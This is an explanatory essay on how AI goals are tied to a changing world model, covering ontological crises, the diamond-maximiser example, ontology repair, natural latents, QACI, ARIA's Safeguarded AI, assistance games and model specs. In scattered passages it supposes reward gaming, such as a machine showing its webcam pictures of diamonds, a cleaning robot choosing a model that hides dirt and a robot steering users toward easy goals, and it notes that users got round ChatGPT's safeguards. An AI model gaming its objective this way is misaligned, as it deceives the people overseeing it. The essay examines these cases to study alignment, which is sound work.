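A tracker gives detections the same number if they meet its criterion for being the same object, and designers disagree about which criterion is best. *Learning to Divide and Conquer for Online Multi-Target Tracking* (2015) is inspired by a psychological theory that people follow objects by their continuous path, even if their appearance changes. *Spatiotemporal Knowledge Graphs as Persistent Scene Memory for Embodied Question Answering* (2025) relies less on position. Its language model compares each object in a new stretch of video with the stored ones, by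 type, description and surroundings, to determine whether it is new. This helps when somebody has moved a box between two stretches of video. But if somebody has swapped the box for another of the same make, matching by description will probably give both boxes the same number, and a robot ordered to guard the first will guard the second. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), several current benchmarks test whether trackers keep an object's identity while it is hidden and after it reappears.

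### Which fragments belong together

Before a robot can follow an object, it has to determine which parts of the picture belong to that object. Guarino and Welty call this a question of unity, like "Is the collar part of my dog?", and distinguish it from questions of identity, like "Is that my dog?"

Pajarinen, Lundell and Kyrki (2020), in *POMDP Manipulation Planning under Object Composition Uncertainty*, studied robots handling a heap of unfamiliar objects. Their software divides the image into more patches than there are objects, then samples ways to group the patches into objects and gives each grouping a probability. The robot chooses its actions using all the sampled groupings, and the software updates their probabilities after each grasp attempt. If the robot lifts a supposed object, the software discards the groupings that don't include it. If the grasp fails, the groupings that include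 the object become less likely but remain possible, since the grip may have been bad.

Suppose a red patch and a white patch touch, and the robot gives even odds to one red box with a white label and to two separate boxes. It tries to lift both patches as a single object. If they are one box, the grasp works 80% of the time, and if they are two, it never works. A success proves that there is one box. After a failure, the probability of one box is

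(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.17

The planner tries such grasps only when they are expected to help with the task, such as moving everything red to another place. In simulations and on two kinds of robot arm, keeping several groupings worked better than using only the most likely one, and planning several steps ahead worked better than choosing the best next move.

Grasping something shows which patches move together, but people don't always count objects that way. Two boxes taped together lift as one, while a loose lid may stay behind when its box is lifted. A robot that receives a reward of 1 for each box it delivers could therefore get 1 for the taped pair and 2 for the box and its lid.

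## When the system's ontology changes

The robots that miscounted boxes had boxes in their models, but a system that keeps learning may replace its model with a better one that describes the world in other terms. Suppose a robot stops representing boxes and instead represents sheets of cardboard and the joints between them. The new model predicts more because it also covers crushed boxes and loose lids, but it contains no object that the predicate Box applies to.

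If the robot treats the extension of Box as empty, its goals still have truth values, but the values are useless. Whatever the robot does, "Some box is in the kitchen", ∃x (Box(x) ∧ In(x, k)), is false and "Every box is dry", ∀x (Box(x) → Dry(x)), is true. A robot ordered to keep the boxes dry can therefore leave them out in the rain and still meet its goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) introduced the term "ontological crisis" for this situation. An ontology here consists of the kinds of objects, properties and relations that a model uses to describe the world.

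### Diamonds in a world without basic atoms

The standard example is a machine that has to make as much diamond as possible. It appears in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky started for discussions of AI safety. Diamond seems to have an exact definition: carbon atoms, each bound to four other carbon atoms. If the basic items of the machine's model are atoms, the definition is a short formula:

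InDiamond(x) ↔ Carbon(x) ∧ ∃⁼⁴y (Carbon(y) ∧ Bonded(x, y))

Here ∃⁼⁴y means "there are exactly four y such that". The utility is the number of atoms for which InDiamond is true.

The formula can fail because the designers don't know what the world is made of. If carbon atoms turn out to be arrangements of something else, an accurate model may have no basic items of the type "carbon". The formula can also fail when the designers know what diamonds are, because they may not know how the machine's model represents them. Arbital illustrates this with AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that considers every program that could be producing its inputs. The program that best predicts AIXI's webcam may simulate a room with a diamond ring in it. The designers can interpret only the program's output, which predicts the webcam's next bits, and have no general rule for finding the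 ring among its internal states. Rewarding AIXI when the webcam shows diamonds wouldn't help, since it could put pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam.

This is different from a robot's uncertainty about how many boxes a house contains. In that case every possible world contained boxes, and the robot could become more certain by looking again. But further observation of the world doesn't show the designers which part of the machine's model represents the diamonds, and new evidence often makes the machine change its model.

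Designers could try to prevent a change of ontology by allowing the system only models in which the world is made of indivisible atoms. In an example from Arbital, such a system learns the results of nuclear physics experiments, which no simple world of indivisible atoms would produce. The simplest explanation its models still allow is that an enormous computer, itself made of atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to the system's webcam. The system then tries to make diamonds in the world outside that computer.

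Allowing other models doesn't help if the utility function gives every world without basic atoms the same value. Suppose the machine is 99.9% sure that it lives in such a world. One plan would turn a mountain into what we call diamond. Another would do nothing here, but would add one diamond to the outer world if there is one. The first plan adds nothing to expected utility and the second adds 0.001, so the machine chooses the second.

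The obvious repair is to interpret "carbon atom" as an atom with six protons in its nucleus, but this includes carbon-14, which the old formula did not address. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as the most common kind of carbon, but it has two more neutrons, and half of it turns into nitrogen within about 5,700 years. Somebody has to decide whether it counts. Arbital compares this with deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, which becomes pressing once people describe a person as a combination of brain regions and mental abilities, some of which chimpanzees have. The machine could ask its programmers, but it may also fail to find anything in its new model that matches the predicate "programmer".

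According to Arbital, these problems are likely to arise well before a machine discovers new physics. A practical system wouldn't model an aeroplane atom by atom, and it might change how it represents things just because it found a way that needs less computation.

### Translating a goal from four squares to five

De Blanc's method keeps the utility function unchanged and translates the states. Suppose U gives a value to each state of the old model, O₀, and φ maps each state of the new model, O₁, to a state of O₀. The value of a new state s is then U(φ(s)). If s has no exact counterpart, φ instead gives probabilities for several old states, and the value of s is the average of their values, weighted by those probabilities.

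Each model has a finite number of hidden states. When the system takes an action x, the model moves to another state with probabilities given by a matrix Tˣ, and the state produces a sensor reading with probabilities given by a matrix A. De Blanc looks for φ together with a map in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it may not be an exact inverse. The two maps should let each model stand in for the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, one can translate the state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. This prediction, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, should be close to T₁ˣ. The sensor readings should agree too, so A₀φ should be close to A₁. With the same requirements in the other direction, the best maps are those that minimise

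Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as the second becomes a worse approximation of the first.

De Blanc tested this on one example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It found several solutions that no small step could improve, and the best of ten runs gave the translation below. The last column shows how the same map would translate another goal, standing on the second square.

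| New square | Old square | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still prefers the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc notes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the ends, but the middle square of the new corridor translates back to itself with a probability of only 28%, and otherwise almost always to a neighbouring square.

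The right end is also an easy case, because the agent gets a sensor reading there that it gets nowhere else. The method uses only the structure of the two models, so it can't distinguish states that play the same role in that structure. Suppose a robot can turn over a coin in a sealed tray but never see it, and its goal is to have heads up. If the old and new models each have two states, a map that matches heads with heads and a map that matches heads with tails both score perfectly. With the second map, the robot would work to keep tails up. This is the permutation argument again, but here the reinterpretation changes what the robot does. A sensor that responded differently to heads and tails would break the tie.

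De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models. A model with 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states. Adding one more fact doubles that number, and φ then needs more than two trillion entries. The method also requires the sensors, the actions and the length of a time step to stay the same, and it doesn't cover continuous models. It is far from able to handle his other example of a crisis, in which an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature replaces classical physics with quantum physics.

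De Blanc imagines a programmer writing the utility function for one model and a computer translating it into all the models the agent might adopt, before anyone switches the agent on. This keeps uncertainty about which model is right separate from uncertainty about which state the world is in. He suggests that one might merge the two in a single large model, in which the programmer gives values to only some of the states. The agent would then have to generalise to the rest, a problem he leaves open.

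### More detail, different concepts and wider surroundings

The corridor gained a square but kept its ends and its moves. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that researchers have treated several problems of very different difficulty as one. Many of them are changes of granularity, in which the new model describes the same thing in more or less detail, as when water molecules become hydrogen and oxygen atoms. He divides these further:

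| Change | Example | What a translation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reduction | heat becomes the motion of molecules | a bridge law that links the old predicate to the new ones |
| Multiple realisability | many gene combinations produce blue eyes | every combination, or a theory of what they have in common |
| Incommensurability | Newton's "mass" becomes Einstein's | an understanding of both theories |

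A bridge law for the diamond machine would be ∀x (Carbon(x) ↔ SixProtonNucleus(x)), leaving aside the question about carbon-14. A system that knows only one of the gene combinations that produce blue eyes would translate "blue-eyed" too narrowly and have no sign that anything was missing.

The deepest change is incommensurability, an idea Pärnpuu takes from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who held that a new general theory may replace the concepts of the old one without any logical link between them. In Newton's physics, an object's mass doesn't depend on its speed, and the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts. In relativity, rest mass has the first property and total energy divided by c² has the second, but no quantity has both. An objective about mass therefore has two candidate translations, and the old objective doesn't determine which is right, although for a warehouse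 robot they differ far too little to matter.

Pärnpuu puts changes of context in a separate class, in which the model covers more of the surroundings at the same level of detail. He adapts de Blanc's corridor into a grid of four rows, where the agent can move only along the second row, which has four squares. The top row then gets a fifth square, so "the right end" could mean the end of the agent's own row or a square it can never reach. In another example, an agent drives people to work because this helps the economy. If it learns astronomy and starts to measure its effect on the whole universe, driving one person to work is worth practically nothing.

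For such cases he suggests that the agent simulate both models and keep the one with the higher rate of success. This is reasonable when something outside the model measures success, as in his example of a language program whose text people can compare with human writing. If the agent measures success inside the model, it will keep whichever model makes the goal look easiest. For example, a cleaning robot would score best with a model that omits the space under the sofa, because any dirt there would not count.

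Some predicates should be dropped when the ontology changes. Pärnpuu imagines a medieval engineer who believes that witches cause disease and builds a machine to get rid of witches. A better model contains bacteria and viruses, but no bridge law connects "witch" to them. If the engineer wrote the goal as "there are no witches", it is already true in the better model and the machine stops, whereas "there is no disease" would still leave the machine a goal to translate into the new model's terms.

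People can at least see when an ontological crisis stops a machine. Pärnpuu reproduces a classification by Stuart Armstrong, who rates a crisis as most dangerous when it adds a lot of noise to the utility function, because people would struggle to notice the change.

### A planner that adds an argument to a predicate

On a small scale, a program can repair its own predicates. McNeill and Bundy's *Dynamic, automatic, first-order ontology repair by diagnosis of failed plan execution* describes a planner that revises its ontology when a plan fails. The planner works by requesting services from other programs. In the paper's example, it acts for a researcher who wants to submit a paper and attend a conference.

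1. The planner asks a publication program to accept the file My-Paper.ps. The program asks whether the paper is a PDF, the planner answers no, and the program refuses.
2. The planner had no rule about formats. It adds "the paper is a PDF" to the preconditions of submitting, makes a new plan that converts the file first, and submits the paper.
3. It then tries to register the researcher. It expects a question that fits its own predicate, Money(PA, 100), meaning that the planning agent has 100 to spend. The registration program asks about Money(PA, CreditCard, amount) instead, and then refuses.
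4. The planner concludes that Money has an additional argument for the type of payment. It finds out what type of thing the argument is, and rewrites every statement that contains Money.
5. After checking that it can pay by credit card, it makes another plan, registers the researcher and books a room.

The clue each time is what McNeill and Bundy call a surprising question, one that doesn't match any precondition the planner knows. The planner compares it with the questions it expected:

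| Surprising question | Repair |
|---|---|
| Same predicate, different number of arguments | add or remove an argument |
| Same predicate, an argument of the wrong type | change the type of that argument |
| A broader or narrower predicate | replace the old predicate with it |
| No known connection | add a precondition |

After the repair, the old statement Money(PA, 100) is missing the type of payment. The planner fills in "credit card" if the conversation justifies it. Otherwise, it inserts a placeholder and stops using the statement in plans.

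A goal that contains the predicate has the same gap. Suppose the researcher wants to have 100 left after the trip, and the goal was written as Money(PA, 100). It could become Money(PA, Cash, 100) or ∃m Money(PA, m, 100). The second version is true even if the researcher has no cash but has 100 of credit left on the card. The registration program can give the planner the number of arguments Money takes, but only the researcher can say which version of the goal is right.

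McNeill and Bundy tested the planner with seven ontologies, and it repaired every kind of mismatch they had designed it for. For four of the seven, they had to create the mismatches themselves. The planner assumes that the other programs are honest and helpful, and that their ontologies started out much like its own. *Towards a Theory of Diagnosis of Faulty Ontologies* (Bundy, 2011) adds that the planner treats each service program as the final authority on its own service, so the planner always changes its own ontology to fit.

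It also learns only from failed plans. An unnecessary precondition makes plans longer but doesn't make them fail, so the planner never removes it. The robot that collected its reward from a red cushion would never have triggered a repair, because its records showed that every plan had succeeded.

Bundy describes a related program, GALILEO, which repairs theories in physics when their predictions disagree with observations. It can split one concept into several. For example, the rotation speeds of spiral galaxies might lead it to split "matter" into visible matter, dark matter and the total, and any objective about matter would then have to refer to one of the three. A later paper, *Automating Theory Repair in First Order Logic* (Wong, Li and Bundy, 2023), extends another repair system from Datalog, a restricted language, to first-order logic.

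### What every later model will contain

Bridge laws and repaired predicates connect two known models, but a designer would also like to know which concepts will be definable in a model that nobody has seen. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give conditions for this in *Natural Latents*. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

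Suppose X₁ is a set of 25 photographs of a box taken in the morning, and X₂ is another 25 taken in the afternoon. Each photograph has an independent 20% chance of showing the wrong colour, red or blue. Alice's latent is the true colour, and it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent is known. For someone who knows that the box is red, the morning's photographs contain no further information about the afternoon's.
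- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂. A majority of 25 photographs shows the wrong colour less than once in a thousand times, so either set is very nearly enough.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions natural. Their example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any moderately large portion of the gas reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of two distant portions are approximately independent.

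They prove that, if both agents' latents satisfy mediation, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's exactly when hers is natural. If it is natural, each set of photographs reveals it, and Bob's latent contains everything that connects the two sets, so his latent must determine hers. For instance, Bob might keep track of which factory painted the box, which would determine the colour. Conversely, Bob could choose either the morning's or the afternoon's photographs as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is a function of whatever Bob chooses, it must therefore be a function of each set alone, which is redundancy.

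An objective that depends on the colour can then carry over to Bob's model. If h computes the colour from Bob's latent, the value of a state s in his model is U(h(s)). This has the same form as de Blanc's translation, with a proof that h exists. Redundancy is enough for this, because the same argument shows that Bob's latent determines anything that both sets reveal, even if it is only part of what they share.

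The theorem also holds approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. Knowing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other batch's result, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair toss. The theorem guarantees that the bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits. But the approximation can be too poor to use. With one photograph in each set instead of 25, either set leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the colour of the box.

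The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Scientists usually adopt a new theory because the old one made a wrong prediction, so the guarantee covers only what the old theory got right. The theorem also doesn't show how to find h inside a neural network. As Wentworth and Lorell say, agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

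The theorem does not show that human concepts are natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell point to signs that different minds often form similar concepts: children learn words from a few examples, and researchers find recognisable human concepts inside neural networks. These signs make it plausible that many everyday concepts are natural latents, but each concept needs its own check. "Belongs to Alice" probably fails for photographs of boxes, because two identical boxes can have different owners. Even for concepts that pass, the theorem would not distinguish Quine's rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, because it treats latents that determine each other as equivalent.

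### Pointing to a file instead of a diamond

Another proposal avoids translation by keeping references to the world out of the goal. *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change*, by a member of the research organisation Orthogonal, argues against goals made of human concepts that an AI has to find in its own ontology, because that ontology changes as the AI learns. It proposes that the goal should be a mathematical expression whose value is fixed whatever the AI believes, just as the trillionth digit of π is fixed before anyone computes it.

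The expression still has to be connected to our world, and Orthogonal's plan, called QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), is to make it point to a piece of data. Someone stores a question, q, as a file on a computer and later stores an answer. The expression refers to the answer that would have been stored if the file had contained a different question, q′. In Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, the first q′ is a request such as "return a good scoring of actions". The expression treats the answer as a function that gives each possible action a score from 0 to 1, and the AI looks for an action with a high score.

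To find q without naming a computer or a planet, the expression ranges over all the universes that a universal quantum computer could simulate and, in each universe, over pairs of programs, f and g. Program f splits a complete state of the world into q and everything else. Program g puts the state back together with any other string of the same length in q's place. If the whole world were the string 01101100 and q were its middle four bits, 1011, f would return 1011 and the remainder 01…00. Given that remainder and 0001, g would return 01000100.

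Four bits occur by chance in many places, but a random string of a million bits practically never does, so q has to be long. Leake and Persson add several safeguards against finding the wrong string:

- Simple and fast programs count for more, and so do altered worlds that share more of their past with the original.
- If a pair of programs finds q in several states of the world, the expression keeps those closest in time to the expected place, so that an attacker can't capture it by planting copies elsewhere.
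- Two other large pieces of data, one from before the question and one from after it, have to turn up in the same universe.
- The answer has to begin with a signature computed from the answer and q′ together. They provisionally set its length at 2³¹ bits, or about 268 megabytes.

A change in physics matters less here than for diamonds. If quantum fields turn out to consist of something else, a different program f will read the computer's memory, but q will still be the same string of bits.

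Several readers of Orthogonal's post doubted that anyone could put morality into a formula. The QACI expression takes the scoring from whoever writes the answer, so it doesn't have to define morality itself. Another reader wanted the method tested first on an easier goal, such as maximising diamond. The reply was that diamond is harder, because it requires pointing to a physical thing, and that QACI would solve it if the people answering wanted diamonds. But those people would have to write a scoring function that favours diamonds, which is the problem the original designers couldn't solve. They could ask themselves further questions through the same mechanism, but this would only give them more time to think, not a particular method for writing the function.

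The expression might also fail to find the right data. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* says that the extracting function would return garbage in the great majority of other worlds, and expresses the hope that the correct cases will outweigh the noise. Suppose, for example, that the computer keeps a backup copy of q that nobody reads. A program can extract the backup as easily as the original, but replacing it with q′ changes nothing that the person answering sees, so there are no real answers to q′, only accidental matches. Leake and Persson rescale the answers for each location of the question, so that a location doesn't lose weight because its answer is hard to find. This appears to give the accidental matches at the backup as much weight as real answers would have.

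No computer could evaluate a sum over all these universes, so the AI would have to estimate it using its own model of the world, with whatever ontology it has at the time. A poor model would give a poor estimate of what the person would have answered, but a better model should improve it. This is an advantage over the diamond formula, where the machine that could only model the world as atoms responded to better evidence by optimizing for a world that didn't exist.

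## Whether an objective should leave nothing to interpretation

The QACI expression is purely mathematical, but whoever writes the answer still determines how it scores actions. Designers of ordinary objectives also have to decide where to rely on people's judgement. They can settle every meaning before the system starts, or leave some for the system to infer from what people do and say.

### What a guarantee needs

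An ambitious case for settling meanings in advance comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want AI systems to carry a mathematical guarantee, which three components produce. A world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or at least limits the probability that it doesn't. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

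1. Dangerous systems need a quantitative guarantee, and tests alone can't provide one.
2. A guarantee is always about some specification, so the specification has to be exact.
3. People can inspect an exact specification, and a computer can check a proof that the system meets it.
4. If the system interprets the rules itself, errors can enter at a point that the proof doesn't cover.

To support the first premise, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. They also mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. But bridge engineers had an easier predicate, since people rarely disagree about whether a bridge has collapsed.

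The guarantee also depends on the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps gives a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the system meets the specification. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 37% if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9% if ε is one in a million.

The third premise combines two checks. A computer can compare a program with its specification, but only people can tell whether the specification is what they wanted. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification for it, and expert reviewers labelled it strong. Apart from a clause against repeats, it required

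∀x (InResult(x) → InFirst(x) ∧ InSecond(x))

An empty result satisfies this specification, whatever is in the lists. Replacing → with ↔ fixes the fault. An automatic test found it by altering correct outputs and counting how many of the altered ones the specification rejected. This counts against relying on expert readers, but it also supports formality, because nobody could run the same test on a rule in English without first choosing a person or model to interpret it.

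The second premise is hard to defend for words like "harm", which Dalrymple and colleagues themselves call a vague predicate. They warn that a measurable substitute may track harm well in normal situations but stop doing so once a system optimises for it. They rank specifications from level 0, where there is no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in all contexts. Rules in natural language that a black-box AI interprets are at level 2. At level 4 the specification is a logical formula, but neural networks determine where some of its predicates apply, so part of the interpretation happens in the labelling function.

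Their proposal doesn't depend on reaching level 7, because a specification can be stricter than safety requires. For example, a kitchen robot could be required to keep its blade off whenever anything warmer than 25 degrees is within two metres. The blade would also stop for cats and kettles, but nobody would have to define "person", though somebody in a well-insulated coat might still be at risk. Dalrymple and colleagues add that some useful properties are already easy to state, such as that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain pathogens. They also require a specification that the system can satisfy completely, unlike "make as many paperclips as possible", so that it has no reason to do more once it has met the specification.

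### What has become of Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas, Safeguarded AI, which began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. According to Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, the programme originally aimed to show frontier AI working in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. These demonstrations were meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

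In late 2025 ARIA stopped a competition to choose a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million went instead to open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs.

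ARIA then cancelled the second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, explains that the demonstrations were meant to offer an alternative to releasing powerful AI as a general chat service, but that the hypothesis that developers might hold back high-risk models had turned out to be false. Ammann, who has taken over as director, also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

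ARIA has so far reported mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models from what it learned. A funding call that closed in July 2026 was for teams to build and verify security-critical software, or to attack it. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. In an earlier American military programme, verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

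ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, so they aren't evidence that formalising "harm" proved too hard. Still, the new field suits the method better, because a firewall's specification can refer to addresses and data packets instead of people's welfare. Ammann expects that as AI automates the proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit. Part of the programme therefore works on helping people write and question specifications, and another part works on whose preferences should decide how much risk is acceptable.

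### A goal the robot has to find out

In an assistance game, the designer leaves the goal unspecified and gives the robot a reason to learn it. One version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, has two players, a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities as it watches and listens.

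Suppose Alice wants one of two boxes, and the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that she wants the red one. Bringing the right box is worth 1, bringing the wrong one is worth 0, and asking subtracts 0.1. Fetching the red box straight away has an expected value of 0.7, while asking first gives 0.9, so the robot asks. It asks whenever its best guess has a probability below 0.9, so if it were already 95% sure, it would fetch the box without asking.

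Each possible goal in this game is an exact set of states, and the robot is unsure only about which set is right. The weakness is that the list of possible goals may be incomplete. If Alice wants a green box and that goal isn't on the list, the robot may become 95% sure that she wants the red one and stop asking.

Dalrymple and colleagues object that people's behaviour often fits several reward functions, even with unlimited data. If the red box always stands nearest the door, watching Alice take it doesn't show whether she cares about the colour or the distance. They also object that the conclusions depend heavily on assumptions about how behaviour reflects preferences. Defenders of assistance games can reply to the first objection that the robot could ask Alice about a case where the two explanations predict different choices. The second objection is harder to answer, because the robot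 also needs assumptions to learn from what Alice tells it.

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) remove the fixed list of goals in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*. Their open-universe assistance games build on the open-universe POMDPs of Srivastava, Russell and colleagues, and represent goals as a set of English sentences that can grow, shrink and change during a conversation. For example, a user begins with "buy cake ingredients", then specifies a vanilla cake for 12, and later rules out dairy.

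The reward is the number of current goals that the state satisfies, so somebody has to decide what counts as one goal. "A vanilla cake for 12 without dairy" could be one goal or three. A robot that maximised this number would gain from splitting requests into more goals, or from steering the user towards goals that are easy to satisfy.

Ma and colleagues use a language model rather than training a robot on this reward. Their method, GOOD, has the model propose sets of goals from the latest round of conversation, discard the implausible ones and compare the rest in pairs. Each set collects α winning points and β losing points from these comparisons, and its score is α/(α + β). Sets that score high enough guide the next action, while low scores can prompt another question.

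They tested the ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions with five options each:

| Method | Right answer among the candidates | Model has to propose the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison in pairs | 100% | 33% |
| Asking a model for the likeliest goal, or for probabilities | 56–63% | 27–34% |
| Answering directly from the full question | not applicable | 37% |

Pairwise comparison worked perfectly when the right answer was among the candidates. The advantage disappeared when the model had to propose the candidates itself, so proposing the right goal was harder than comparing candidates. With an open universe, the robot is no longer limited to the designer's list, but it can still fail to think of what Alice wants.

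In simulated grocery shopping, housework and programming, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat systems that worked from the conversation or a summary of it, at a slightly higher cost per round. Language models played the users and awarded the scores. On subsets of the shopping and housework tasks, the models' scores correlated well with human raters' scores (0.99 for carts and 0.85 for actions), but nobody has yet shown that real customers would get what they wanted.

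### Relying on judgement

Companies that build language models mostly write the models' objectives in ordinary language. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its description of how its models should behave around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. It kept firm boundaries but retired much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations that instructions don't cover. Anthropic made a similar choice in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, which mainly explains values and the reasons for them and reserves absolute prohibitions for a short list of extreme cases.

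LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, gives a philosophical argument that points the same way. He claims that linguistic communication is a necessary condition for robust value alignment. In outline:

1. An objective function is only a stand-in for what people want, and covers only part of what they value.
2. People know things about their own wishes that the system doesn't.
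3. Simple signals can convey simple wishes, but complex wishes in a complex environment need a language whose parts combine freely, so that people can be as specific as necessary.
4. So a system can't be robustly aligned with people unless they can communicate with it in such a language.

LaCroix supports this with the example of children, whose intelligence matches ours and whom we control only partly. People teach them subtle norms largely by talking. He also compares today's objective functions, which are rigid once written, with the failures of earlier AI that relied on hand-written symbols.

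The third step gives no reason to prefer English to logic. First-order formulas also combine freely, and "a box for each room" shows that they can be more specific than an English sentence. Conversation also lets people notice and correct misunderstandings, but they could have that conversation about a formula. The claim of necessity also seems too strong, since humans aligning their values through language doesn't show that no other method could work. LaCroix also offers a weaker version, that linguistic communication is highly valuable for aligning values. This is plausible, and it counts against any plan in which the conversation ends when the system starts work, because the system will keep having to apply open-textured words to cases that nobody had discussed.

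### One rule, several readings

Some evidence supports the fourth premise of the argument for exactness, that errors enter through interpretation. He et al. took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic used at the time, showed five open-weight language models real conversations with a chatbot, and asked whether each response complied with a given rule. For 20 of the rules, the models gave conflicting answers in more than half the cases. For two rules, they did so in more than 85% of cases. One of these two required that a response "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

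Requiring all five models to agree is a strict test. If each model independently gave the usual answer 87% of the time, all five would agree in only about half the cases. But failing to agree in 85% of cases is still bad, since five models that answered yes or no by tossing coins would fail to agree in 94%.

Part of the disagreement came from how broadly the models interpreted a rule. All five tended towards broad readings, most clearly for a rule about minimising existential risks, but most favoured narrow readings of a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism. Prescribing a method of interpretation helped more with some rules than others. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only a few of the 12 methods reduced the disagreement.

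Each of these rules was a single sentence, whereas OpenAI's Model Spec is a long, detailed document. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested the 2025 version in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a manager about to address the board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% of IT costs.

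Twelve models from four companies responded, and the researchers scored how far each response favoured each value, from 0 to 6. In more than 70,000 cases the responses diverged substantially across most models. Much of this says little about interpretation, because the companies train their models on different documents. The better evidence comes from five OpenAI models that share one specification. Three judge models received the whole document and voted on whether each response complied:

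| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five models comply | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among the five | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

If five very different responses all fail, the rules may leave no acceptable response, and Zhang and colleagues found principles that contradict each other in such cases. Any two judges also agreed only about 70% of the time, although they had the same text. If they had guessed, but given each verdict as often as they did, they would have agreed about 48% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement.

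The requests were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. They also don't transfer directly to the 2026 documents, which rely on fewer detailed rules. Shorter guidance may contain fewer contradictions, but it leaves more cases to the model's judgement.

Computers that evaluated the same formula on the same labels would always agree, even if the formula was wrong, so no disagreement would prompt anyone to recheck it. When readers of an English rule disagree, their disagreement at least shows where the rule is unclear. He and colleagues add that lawmakers sometimes leave a rule broad on purpose, so that it can adapt to unforeseen circumstances. But they consider this riskier for AI, because appeals and binding precedents limit how laws are interpreted, and current methods of training models on written rules have nothing comparable.

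### Clarifying before acting

A system can also use ordinary language to find out what the user wants, and then write the result down exactly. Lahiri's example is the request to remove duplicates from a list. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs twice, which gives 1, 3, 4. A program called TiCoder handles such requests as follows:

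1. A language model writes several candidate programs and a set of possible tests.
2. TiCoder looks for inputs on which the candidates give different outputs. The list 1, 2, 3 would be useless here, because both readings leave it unchanged.
3. It shows the user one such input with a proposed output and asks whether that output is right.
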